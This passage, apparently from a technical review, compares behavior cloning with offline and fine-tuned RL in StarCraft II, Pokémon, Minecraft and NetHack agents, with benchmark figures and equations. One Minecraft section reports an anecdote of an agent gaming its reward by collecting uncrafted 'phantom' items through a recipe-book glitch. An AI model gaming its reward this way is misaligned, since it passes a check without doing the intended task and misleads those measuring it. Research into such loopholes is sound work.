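Knowing who won helps mainly because the recorded players make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that cloning assumes expert data, while offline RL can also use weaker play.

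### The AlphaStar Unplugged benchmark

Mathieu and colleagues built AlphaStar Unplugged to compare offline methods on human StarCraft II games. About 20 million of these games are public. The team selected nearly 5 million from a few consecutive versions of the game, then kept the 1.4 million played by people with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500. Each game provides two training episodes, one from each player's side, for a total of 2.8 million episodes, or more than 30 years of play.

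Agents are not allowed to learn from new games, but researchers can run test games to measure an agent and tune its settings. Every agent has to play all three races on ten maps. This is harder than the task each AlphaStar agent had, which was to play one race. An agent's Elo rating comes from games against the "very hard" built-in bot, which is the strongest one that doesn't cheat, and six reference agents that the team trained.

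The simplest reference agent is a clone that receives, during training, the MMR of the player it is copying as an extra input. When the clone plays, the team sets this input to the maximum. The clone therefore has some information about each player's skill but none about who won.

### One step of improvement on human play

The most direct method that worked was an offline *actor-critic*, which trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a value function (the critic). The network first learns to predict the player's action, as any clone does, and also the result of the game. Its value function V minimizes the squared error

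½ Σₜ (V(sₜ) − z)²

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. V therefore estimates how well the recorded players do from a given situation. It favored the eventual winner at 72% of steps.

The team then froze V, copied the clone's weights into a new policy π, and trained π on the recordings. In its simplest form, the update is

Δθ ∝ ρₜ · (r + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) · ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ

The reward r is zero until the game ends, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Training makes an action more probable if the value rises after it, for example from 0.1 to 0.3, and less probable if the value falls. A player who opened well but lost later still gets credit for the opening. The actual agent compared situations 32 to 64 steps apart.

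The factor ρₜ corrects for a person, not π, having chosen the action. It is the probability π gives the action divided by the probability people give it, capped at 1. The human probabilities are unknown, so the agent uses the clone's estimates instead. If π has become a tenth as likely as the clone to choose an action, that action's update counts for a tenth as much. An "emphatic" version of the agent adds another weight, built up from the ratios at earlier steps, to make training more stable.

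RL adjusted only two of the seven parts of each action: the action type and the delay before the next action. The clone still determined which units acted and where they went.

An action that raises V is better than the average human choice, provided that play in the rest of the game is about as good as typical human play. Training π to favor such actions is one step of policy improvement, and researchers call methods that stop there *one-step offline RL*. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* that a single step beat the published results of repeated improvement on a large part of D4RL, a collection of simpler offline tasks.

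### Why repeated improvement failed

A second step would require the value of the new policy, π, because π no longer plays like the people in the recordings. Mathieu and colleagues tried continuously updating the value function to follow π. The win rate against the built-in bot rose at first and then fell, while π kept moving further from human play.

Nobody in the recordings played like π, so the network has to extrapolate from little evidence to estimate how well π does. If it overrates an action, π chooses that action more often and moves even further from the data. An agent that could play new games would try the overrated action, lose, and correct the estimate. Stopping early would have preserved the initial gain, but the team ruled this out because choosing when to stop requires playing new games.

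Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak results of repeated improvement in general. Estimates of a policy's value are noisy when the data come from a different policy, and repeatedly optimizing against them magnifies the errors. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that one-step methods avoid this because they never evaluate a policy on actions outside the data.

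Q-learning suffers from a particularly bad form of the problem. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action in every situation, and trains each estimate toward the target

r + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

Taking the maximum tends to select an action whose value the network has overestimated. If 100 actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.25 on average. Training passes this inflated value back to the preceding situation, where taking the maximum again can inflate it further. The recordings cover too few of the possible actions to correct many of these errors.

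The Q-learning agents of Mathieu and colleagues won no games against the very hard bot, even though they only had to estimate values for the type of action. Their training was unstable, their value estimates were poor, and the standard fixes did not help. Four other, more cautious methods based on action values won 83% to 84% of games against the same bot, no better than the plain clone, which won 84%. The value of a situation is easier to learn than the value of every action in it, which probably explains why the actor-critic succeeded where these methods didn't.

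The team trained a clone with the result of the game as an input and set that input to "win" during play. This did not help either, and the input seemed to have no effect on how the agent played.

### What outcomes added and what search added

The highest-rated reference agent is a supervised version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of a game. Its network learns from the recordings to predict the player's actions and the final result, and its training includes no policy improvement. When the agent plays, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, limited to a small sample of actions from the policy.

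| Agent | Search during play | Elo | Gain over the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | 1,380 | – |
| Supervised MuZero, search turned off | No | 1,425 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned cloning | No | 1,485 | 105 |
| Offline actor-critic | No | 1,548 | 168 |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | No | 1,563 | 183 |
| Supervised MuZero | Yes | 1,578 | 198 |

The comparison between the offline actor-critic and the plain clone is the best measure of what learning from game outcomes adds. The actor-critic's 168-point lead corresponds to winning about 72% of games against the clone. Longer training can't explain much of this lead, because the actor-critic trained on 11 billion observations and the clone had already stopped improving by 10 billion. The sampling temperature doesn't explain it either, since the two agents' results against the built-in bot show that both used 0.8.

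Fine-tuned cloning, which gives the clone extra training on top players' wins, recovered a good part of this gain and finished only 63 points below the actor-critic. Selecting wins is a crude way of using outcomes, so this agent is not a pure imitation baseline. Its 105-point gain also reflects the selection of very strong players, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The actor-critic did better without that selection by learning which actions helped in games at every level above 3,500 MMR.

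Search added 153 points to supervised MuZero. Without search, it already led the clone by 45 points, which Mathieu and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect of learning the value function. The gain from search also depends on game outcomes, because the value function it uses was trained on them. The actor-critic uses outcomes to improve the policy during training, while search uses them during play. Both approaches gained about the same amount, so search seems to be an alternative way of using outcomes more than a separate source of strength.

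When the team used search to produce training targets, the policy collapsed onto a few actions with inflated values. They also trained a new network to copy the search's choices, but adding search to that network made it worse than both the copy alone and the original search agent. In Hex, by contrast, repeatedly cloning a search kept producing stronger policies, presumably because each round included new games.

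The top three agents are within 30 points of each other, which is too close for their order to mean much. A 15-point lead predicts a win rate of 52%. Against the very hard bot, the search agent won 95% of games and the ordinary actor-critic won 98%.

The gain from outcomes looks mostly like sharpening. The recordings contain only actions that people took, and the actor-critic kept the clone's choice of units and targets. It could still play games unlike any in the data, for example by combining one player's opening with another player's way of fighting. Making a bad action less probable also makes every alternative more probable, including actions nobody tried. But the agent played no new games during training, so it couldn't find out whether an untried action worked and had little chance of discovering a new skill. The gains of 168 to 198 points are also small compared with the league-trained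 AlphaStar's lead of almost 1,600 over the same clone, although that agent used far more computation as well as new games.

### The 90% win rate against the older clone

Mathieu and colleagues also emphasize that their offline agents won at least 90% of games against a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaStar clone. This version was trained to play all three races and had a rating of 1,171.

The new plain clone, which did not use outcomes, was 209 points above the older clone, which predicts a win rate of 77%. The offline actor-critic was 377 points above the older clone, so more than half of its advantage came from better imitation. The team had improved the network and its training considerably. For example, removing a memory module of the kind AlphaStar used raised the clone's win rate against the very hard bot from 70% to 84%, and quadrupling the data per update made the same difference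 in another test.

The 90% win rate therefore shows that an agent can become much stronger than the earlier all-race clone without playing any new games. It does not measure how much RL adds to imitation, or show that offline RL beat the best earlier clones. Those were fine-tuned for individual races and had a rating of 1,545, practically the same as the actor-critic's.

### Cloning and offline RL on Pokémon battles

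Competitive Pokémon is a second test on human records. Two players, each with a team of creatures, simultaneously choose whether to use one of their active Pokémon's four moves or switch to another team member. Much of the opponent's team is hidden at first. For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 475,000 battles from Pokémon Showdown, a website where people play ranked battles. Its public recordings show only what a spectator would see, so the researchers had to infer the hidden information to reconstruct each player's view. This gave about 950,000 sequences with 38 million decisions.

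They trained clones and offline RL agents with the same network designs on the same data. In the main comparison, both kinds of agent minimize

−w · log π(a | h)

where h summarizes the battle so far, and only the weight w differs. For the clone, w is always 1. For the RL agents, it depends on the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the recorded action is than the policy's average choice. One version uses exp(βA), so good actions count more. Another sets w to 1 if A is positive and to 0 otherwise, so the agent copies only actions that look better than average.

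In tests against a smaller clone, the RL agents did better than the clones at all three network sizes, from 15 million to 200 million parameters. The choice of RL method made little difference. The value estimates followed the changing policy, an approach that had ruined training in StarCraft II. It probably worked in Pokémon because a player has at most nine options per turn, so the recordings cover the possible actions far better.

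The results against people are harder to interpret. A 15-million-parameter clone won 140 of 378 ranked battles (37%), and a 200-million-parameter RL agent won 221 of 446 (50%). The RL agent had the advantage of being larger, but Showdown tends to match players of similar strength, which pulls everyone's record toward 50% and hides part of the gap between the two agents.

A flaw in the data also made cloning look worse than it was. When a choice has no effect, for instance because a Pokémon is asleep, the recording often doesn't show what the player chose. Grigsby and colleagues first filled these gaps with guesses from a small early clone. Better guesses made no detectable difference to the RL agents, but they improved the 15-million-parameter clone so much that it overtook the 200-million-parameter clone trained on the old data. The improved clone still ranked below the RL agents. Part of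 RL's original advantage therefore came from disregarding bad labels, which is useful with messy records but has little to do with playing better than the recorded players.

The corrected clone did even better in a later comparison. UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, the developers' project page, reports battles among the team's own agents. Averaged over four versions of the game and two sets of teams, the 200-million-parameter RL agent had an estimated 36.5% chance of beating another agent on the list, and the corrected 15-million-parameter clone had 34.5%. Most of the other agents were much stronger, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, a lead of two percentage points for a network 13 times as large is little evidence for RL on human records alone.

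Much larger gains came from new battles. Grigsby and colleagues had their agents play one another, added these battles to the human data and trained again. The large RL agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a random ranked player, depending on the version of the game. With 4 million added sequences and some changes to the training method, the best agent reached 64% to 80%. In a controlled comparison, the team trained one agent further with 2 million new sequences from battles against itself, and it won 59% to 64% of games against its earlier version. After equally long training on the old data, it won 48% to 54%, so the new battles produced the improvement. The improvement carried over inconsistently to games against people because the agent had adapted to its own style of play.

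Later agents used far more of this data. The agents in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) trained on up to 18 million sequences from battles between agents, alongside 4 million from people, and the strongest could compete with top human players. UT-Austin-RPL attributes almost all of the project's progress to battles between agents. By 2026, that progress included first place on Showdown's human ladder for the oldest version of the game.

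## Minecraft: from cloned video play to diamond tools

In Minecraft, researchers can see whether RL added a step that the clone never took, which win rates in Go and StarCraft II don't show. A player in survival mode starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks and progresses by making tools that can mine better materials. Logs become planks and sticks, which become a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. Smelting the ore in a furnace gives ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Researchers measure an agent by how often it gets each of these items.

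### How VPT turned videos into demonstrations

Most recorded Minecraft play is online video, which shows the screen but not the player's keypresses and mouse movements. A model trained to imitate the player therefore has no actions to predict. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to infer the missing actions.

They first paid contractors to play normally while software recorded their keys and mouse. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. A clone has only the past to go on:

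clone: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

Here oₜ is the frame at step t and T is the end of the clip. Seeing later frames makes it much easier to identify an action. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key. Predicting that keypress in advance requires guessing what the player wants. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right and needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone.

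The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept about 70,000, discarding other game modes and segments with logos or faces over the picture. The inverse dynamics model labeled this video with actions, and the team trained a clone with half a billion parameters on the result for nine days on 720 GPUs. The clone uses a person's controls, choosing keys and mouse movements 20 times a second, and has to make items by dragging materials around in menus.

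Early clones often stood still. People press nothing in 35% of frames, but these clones often pressed nothing in more than 95%. One idle frame probably made the next more likely, which would be a form of compounding error. The team removed idle frames from the training data.

### What cloning alone could do

The base clone, trained on the full 70,000 hours, cut down trees, turned the logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44, and got no further toward a pickaxe.

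Baker and colleagues continued cloning on two narrower sets of demonstrations. One was web videos from the original 70,000 hours with descriptions like "let's play episode 1". The other was recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house from scratch.

| Output relative to the base clone | After early-game videos | After house-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
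| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| Wooden and stone tools | None | Some |

Training on the early-game videos only improved skills the clone already had. After training on the house-building recordings, it also placed its crafting table, made a wooden pickaxe, mined stone and made stone tools. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says the researchers had hoped the house-building recordings would make the early skills more reliable.

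The factor of 213 is hard to reconcile with the hourly rates. Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times what the contractors made. Either the agent made many tables it had no use for, or the comparison used a different baseline.

Imitation can therefore also add skills, if a skill counts as new when the agent first shows it. But the house-building recordings alone did not produce the tools. A network trained on those recordings without the web videos did far worse, and stone tools appeared only when the starting clone had trained on all 70,000 hours of web video. That clone was also seven times as large as the ones trained on less video, so the amount of data may not be the only reason. The web videos include people making stone tools, and the base clone had presumably learned part of the skill without ever showing it. The question of whether training teaches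 a skill or brings it out therefore applies to imitation as well as RL.

### Four runs of reinforcement learning

In the RL stage, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. A reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would almost never have been earned, so the team rewarded every item along the way, up to roughly the quantity a person would need. The full quantity earned 1 point for each kind of wooden or stone item, 2 each for coal and torches, and 4 each for iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe, for a total of 24. Each diamond earned another 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit on either.

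Training took about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of play. To save computation, the team used a clone with 248 million parameters and trained each agent only once.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward, occasional sticks |
| Base clone | Yes | Reward of about 13, everything up to iron ore and furnaces, no ingots |
| Early-game clone | Yes | Reward of about 25, iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
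| Early-game clone | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. It is unclear whether these figures cover ten minutes or the full 20 that the contractors had. The best agent did better than people up to finding diamonds, but it made a diamond pickaxe in only about one in eight of the episodes in which it found any, compared with four in five for people. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have run out of time looking for the others.

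The randomly initialized agent failed at the first step because cutting a log takes dozens of attack presses in a row. An agent trained without the KL penalty, which protects skills the agent isn't yet using, stopped progressing after 100,000 episodes. It ended up making the same four items the early-game clone could already make, so RL only improved existing skills. This run used a lower learning rate than usual, the best of five the team tried. At the usual rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs.

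The team reduced the penalty after every round of training, which let the agent move further from the clone. By the end, the penalty was about a seventh of its original strength.

A clone that plays better isn't necessarily a better starting point for RL. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues compared the early-game clone with the house-building clone, which could already make stone tools. The house-building clone earned more reward at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game clone was ahead and more likely to smelt iron. Copying house-builders may have made smelting less likely, because people who have ten minutes to build a house from wood and dirt don't need a furnace.

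### Why one agent never smelted iron

The agent that started from the base clone learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces. It never learned to smelt the ore into ingots, even though each ingot would have earned it another 4/3 points and the base clone had trained on videos of players smelting.

Baker and colleagues think the clone's probability of smelting was too low, even when it had the materials. RL can reinforce only what the agent actually does, and smelting brings no reward until the ingot is finished. The agent has to put down the furnace, open it, put ore in one slot and fuel in another, and take out the ingot. Suppose it has one chance to do this in each of 700,000 episodes. If it gets each of the five steps right with a probability of 20%, the expected number of successes is

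700,000 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 224

which may well be enough to learn from. At 5% per step, the expected number is 700,000 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.2, and RL will probably never have a success to reinforce. Someone watching the clone play would see no smelting in either case.

These probabilities are invented, and the explanation is a conjecture. The team could have tested it by giving the clone ore and a furnace and counting how often it made an ingot, but reported no such test. Luck may also have mattered. If a run produces about one successful smelt on average, a second run from the same clone might have gotten past the smelting step.

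Another possible explanation is a loophole in the reward, described in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, is a co-author. If a player clicks an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears there without being crafted. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it. In this account, the agent was rewarded for a phantom crafting table and then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The early-game clone had a stronger habit of crafting basic items properly, which may be why it avoided this problem.

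The two accounts conflict. Dharna and colleagues write that RL from the base clone failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports that the agent mined iron ore, which requires a real stone pickaxe, and earned about 13 points. That is close to the 12 points available for everything up to iron ore and furnaces, not counting coal and torches. The anecdote may describe a different run. The agent may also have made real pickaxes but phantom furnaces, which would have earned the point but left it unable to smelt. Neither paper reports checking this.

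If the low-probability explanation is right, the smelting failure supports the view that RL mainly sharpens existing behavior. Two runs had the same reward, algorithm and amount of practice, and differed only in the starting clone. The run that started from the base clone stopped at the furnace, while the run that started from a clone with extra training reached diamonds. The extra training used videos that were already in the base clone's training data, and it produced no visible new behavior. It must have changed probabilities that were too small to notice in play but determined how far RL could go.

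The successful run is also good evidence that RL taught the agent new skills. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested VPT's early-game clone in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The clone never made a wooden pickaxe, and it obtained iron ingots in only 0.1% of episodes, through lucky finds such as loot chests. After RL, VPT's agent made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of ten-minute episodes. The clone in this test may not have been the same size as the one RL started from, but the difference in results is so large that this hardly matters. If failing in 1,000 attempts means that a clone lacks a skill, making an iron pickaxe was a new skill.

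Both views can be right. RL may have given AlphaStar a new skill just by making single actions more reliable, and the same could happen in Minecraft because the agent received a reward for every item. If a clone had a one-in-ten chance of completing each of the 12 steps from logs to diamonds, it would complete all 12 about once in a trillion attempts. But RL can make the first step reliable, which gives the agent many more chances to try the second, and so on. This works only if the next step is likely enough to happen during training, and smelting was apparently too unlikely for the base clone.

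### Dreamer 4 before and after RL

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, allows a cleaner comparison because Hafner and colleagues tested the same network before and after RL. It learned only from 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings and never played the real game during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, Dreamer 3, found diamonds without human data, but with simplified crafting.

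Dreamer 4's network first learns a *world model*, which predicts the next frames of the game from recent frames and the player's actions. It then learns to copy the contractors' actions on 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a subtask is complete. In the RL stage, the agent plays inside the world model, starting from recorded situations. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates what happens next, and the completion predictor supplies the reward. Each policy update depends on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but not on how much. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned policy.

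The table shows how often each agent obtained an item in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game.

| Item | Clone trained from scratch | Clone built on the world model | The same clone after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

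RL hardly changed the success rate for the easier items but raised it much more for the later ones. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. But more than half of the improvement over the clone trained from scratch came from learning to predict video, before any RL.

The agent mined diamonds in none of 1,000 episodes before RL and in seven after. If the cloned and RL agents were equally likely to find diamonds, all seven successes would fall to the same agent only about one time in 64, so the difference is probably real. But the clone may also have been able to mine diamonds, and RL may have produced most of them just by making the earlier steps faster and more reliable. The RL agent found diamonds in about 2.4% of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. At that rate, the clone would have found them in only about four of its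 169 episodes with an iron pickaxe. The clone also made its pickaxe later, which left it less time to search.

This clone already made ingots in more than a quarter of its episodes, so RL avoided the problem that may have stopped VPT's base clone. Starting from recorded situations also helps. If a contractor once stood at a furnace with iron ore, the agent can practice smelting from there without first finding the ore. It can even try actions that the contractor didn't take, which the offline StarCraft II agents could not do. But what it learns depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Hafner and colleagues note that the model's inventory predictions are imprecise. VPT's best agent, which had 25 years of real play, found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, in episodes a sixth as long.

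### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents running on Google's Gemini 4 have gone beyond diamonds and beaten the game. But to tell what RL added, researchers have to compare agents with and without it. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025), RL fine-tuning quadrupled agents' success rates at interacting with the game world, and the agents could also handle worlds they had not trained in. Their success rates must have been above zero before RL, so it seems to have sharpened skills they already had, in a way that carries over to new worlds. Most Minecraft agents built on vision-language models still rely heavily on imitation, according to *GROW* (2026).

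An agent that learned offline without RL has since found diamonds more often than Dreamer 4. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, Mirror, which combines two networks. A video model generates the frames that a good player would see next, and an inverse dynamics model chooses the actions to produce them. After training on recorded play, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate.

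That comparison isn't like for like. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and had already trained on other video, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and learned only from the contractors' gameplay. The two agents also use different rules for choosing the next subgoal, and Mirror's 5.5% is only seven of 128 episodes. Still, an offline agent evidently doesn't need RL to get diamonds, and better imitation can add more than RL added to Dreamer 4.

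Another version of Mirror learned to smelt iron without rewards or recorded actions. Its video model had learned from human play what each step looks like, but its inverse dynamics model started from scratch. When the agent got stuck, the video model kept generating frames in which the next step succeeded. The agent randomly varied its actions until one worked, and the inverse dynamics model learned from the result. After 140 hours of play, this version made iron pickaxes in 15.6% of episodes but found no diamonds. VPT's base clone had also trained on videos of smelting, but its RL stage didn't supply frames showing the next step succeeding, and its attempts at smelting earned no reward until one produced an ingot.

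Ryu and colleagues also replaced the video model's frames with frames from VPT's RL-trained agent, which played ahead in a copy of the game. With this guidance, a new inverse dynamics model reached diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. The system guided by the video model therefore probably failed to reach diamonds because the guidance was poor late in the game, not because it was hard to learn which keys to press.

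## NetHack: when fine-tuning erases or doubles the cloned agent's score

RL fine-tuning can also make an agent worse. In Minecraft, VPT's run without a KL penalty only stopped improving, but in NetHack, fine-tuning without one destroyed most of a clone's skill. Fine-tuning the same clone with a KL penalty doubled its score.

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player picks one of 13 roles, such as monk or wizard, and descends through dozens of levels full of monsters to recover an amulet. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't rely on a memorized map, and they have to start over if their character dies. A winning game usually takes tens of thousands of turns. People often need years to win for the first time, even with outside guides, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

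Most neural agents in NetHack copy AutoAscend, a program that won a 2021 competition. It has 11 hand-written strategies, such as fighting, exploring and choosing safe food, and rules that pick one at every step. Researchers can run AutoAscend for as many games as they want and record every action. Like the web videos of Minecraft, the large public collection of human games doesn't include the players' actions.

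### Adding RL to four network designs

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, trained networks to imitate AutoAscend on about 110,000 of its games, covering all 13 roles. They compared an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, with a larger network that adds a transformer. They also trained a version of each that first predicts which strategy AutoAscend is using, then chooses an action with a part of the network reserved for that strategy.

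The next experiments combined cloning with RL. Each update lowered a weighted sum of the cloning loss on AutoAscend's games and an RL loss on the agent's own games. The RL reward was the increase in the game's score. Every training run took 48 hours on one GPU, and the scores are averages over six runs.

| Network | Clone's score | Score with RL | Change | Dungeon level, clone | Dungeon level, with RL |
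|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 | +83% | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| LSTM with strategies | 931 | 1,551 | +67% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 | +1% | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Transformer with strategies | 1,151 | 1,346 | +17% | 1.26 | 1.32 |

AutoAscend itself scored 8,556 and reached level 3.10 on average.

The transformers gained the least from RL. They were slower and less stable to train with it, so 48 hours may not have been enough. The LSTMs had also imitated AutoAscend poorly, which left more for RL to improve. Better imitation could raise the score as much as RL did. Replacing the plain LSTM with a transformer doubled the clone's score, a slightly larger gain than RL gave the LSTM.

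RL did not take the agents deeper into the dungeon. The plain LSTM agent lasted 8,712 turns instead of 5,351, so it seems to have earned its extra points mostly by staying alive longer on the first level.

### Fine-tuning a stronger clone

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started RL from a much stronger clone, so there was more performance to lose. The clone had learned from 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play and scored 5,218 on average as a human monk, the only character they tested.

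The clone had no value network, and an untrained one would have given the policy meaningless feedback at first. The team therefore trained a value network for 500 million steps while keeping the policy fixed. They then fine-tuned the policy with a standard policy-gradient method, again rewarding increases in the score. The fine-tuned agent scored 647, an eighth of the clone's score and less than the 776 scored by an agent trained with RL from random weights.

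They also tried three ways of preserving what the clone had learned. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalizes changes to the network's weights:

cost = Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the clone's value for weight i, θᵢ is the current value, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the clone's action probabilities depend on that weight. Training can change a weight that hardly affects the clone's behavior with little penalty, but changing an important one adds a large penalty.

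The other two methods use a KL penalty to discourage changes in behavior. The penalty is large when the new policy gives little probability to an action the clone favored. *Rehearsal* applies it in situations from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's recorded games, while *kickstarting* applies it in situations the agent itself reaches. The team kept the rehearsal penalty constant but gradually weakened the kickstarting penalty, halving it about every 35,000 updates.

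| Training | Score | Turns | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL from random weights | 776 | 6,696 | 1.06 |
| Clone, then plain RL | 647 | 7,756 | 1.02 |
| Clone, then RL with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 16,725 | 1.41 |
| Clone, then RL with rehearsal | 7,610 | 22,895 | 1.70 |
| Clone, then RL with kickstarting | 10,588 | 24,436 | 2.66 |

With elastic weight consolidation, the agent's score fell less but still ended up below the clone's. Only the two penalties on behavior let RL improve on the clone.

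The comparison with plain fine-tuning is not fully controlled. RL training often includes a small bonus for spreading probability over many actions, which encourages exploration. Wołczyk and colleagues used this bonus in the plain run, where it may have made the clone somewhat less precise, but turned it off when they used the preservation methods. The bonus can't explain the large differences among the three protected agents, because none of them had it.

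### How skills disappear before they earn reward

The clone rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so nearly all of the agent's experience at the start of fine-tuning came from there. The network uses the same weights on every level, so an update that improves play on the first level can damage play on the fourth, and the agent gets no experience there to correct the damage. By the time the agent could reach the fourth level, it has lost the skills it needs there.

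Wołczyk and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes o = −c on the way out and o = c on the way back, and it has only two weights, w and b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·o + b))

Suppose the agent has practiced only the way back and has learned to walk left 95% of the time there. If it learned this with b = −3 and w = 0, it also walks left 95% of the time on the way out. To learn to fetch the apple, it must raise b, and every increase makes it worse at coming back. If it learned with w = −3/c and b = 0 instead, it already walks right 95% of the time on the way out and has nothing to unlearn. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small, which makes the agent rely more on b, and when the apple was farther away, which delays practice at coming back.

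A real network has too many weights for this kind of analysis, but the explanation also predicts that task order matters. The team tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row, two of which it already knew. When the known tasks came last, plain fine-tuning worked no better than training from scratch, while an agent with rehearsal completed all four in 80% of attempts. When the known tasks came first, plain fine-tuning did about as well as the protected methods. These results strongly support the explanation, at least in the robot tasks.

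But forgetting the deeper levels can't fully explain the collapse in NetHack. The clone also spent most of its games on the first level, yet it scored eight times as much as the agent did after plain fine-tuning. A few games that reached deeper levels may have accounted for much of the clone's average. The agent may also have forgotten how to play late in the game on the first level. A character that has survived for 20,000 turns faces situations that a new one never does, so fine-tuning could erase the skills needed there in the same way.

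### Tests on level 4 and in Sokoban

To test whether agents could still play level 4 even if they never reached it on their own, the researchers had AutoAscend play until it first entered the level and saved 200 such games. At regular intervals during training, the agents continued from these saved games. The plain agent's performance on level 4 dropped soon after fine-tuning began. Elastic weight consolidation helped for a while, and rehearsal and kickstarting helped throughout.

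They repeated the test in Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving these puzzles earns equipment that is very useful later but hardly any points at the time. The plain agent lost this skill too. More experience in Sokoban might not have preserved the skill, because other behavior earned points sooner.

Kickstarting also preserved the Sokoban skill poorly, because its penalty applies only in states the agent visits, and early in training the agent never reached Sokoban. Rehearsal preserved the skill because AutoAscend's recorded games include the puzzles, but the rehearsal agent almost never used it. Over 1,000 complete games per training run, its average Sokoban score rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.04 for the kickstarted agent.

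Kickstarting showed another weakness in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The starting policy could play only the later rooms. Kickstarting failed completely because it made the agent imitate that policy in the early rooms, which the policy could not play. Rehearsal worked well because it applied the penalty only in rooms the policy could play. In NetHack, the clone was reasonable to imitate almost everywhere, so kickstarting could do better.

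Kickstarting also brought the agent's route through the dungeon closer to AutoAscend's. The clone stayed on the first level far more than the program it copied, while the kickstarted agent regularly went deeper. Going deeper was not a new skill, since the clone did sometimes leave the first level. As with AlphaStar, much of RL's gain therefore seems to come from recovering skill already in the demonstrations.

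### AutoAscend still scored higher

Even after RL, the agent scored below its teacher, AutoAscend. AutoAscend averaged 17,274 points as a human monk in the demonstration games used in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023). The clone scored 30% of that and the kickstarted agent 61%, so RL closed a little under half of the gap. The kickstarted agent sometimes scored as much as 50,000 points, but many of its games ended at around 1,000. A single result, such as the 25,822 points that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored in a game described in *Agent Plasticity* (2026), therefore can't be compared with these averages.

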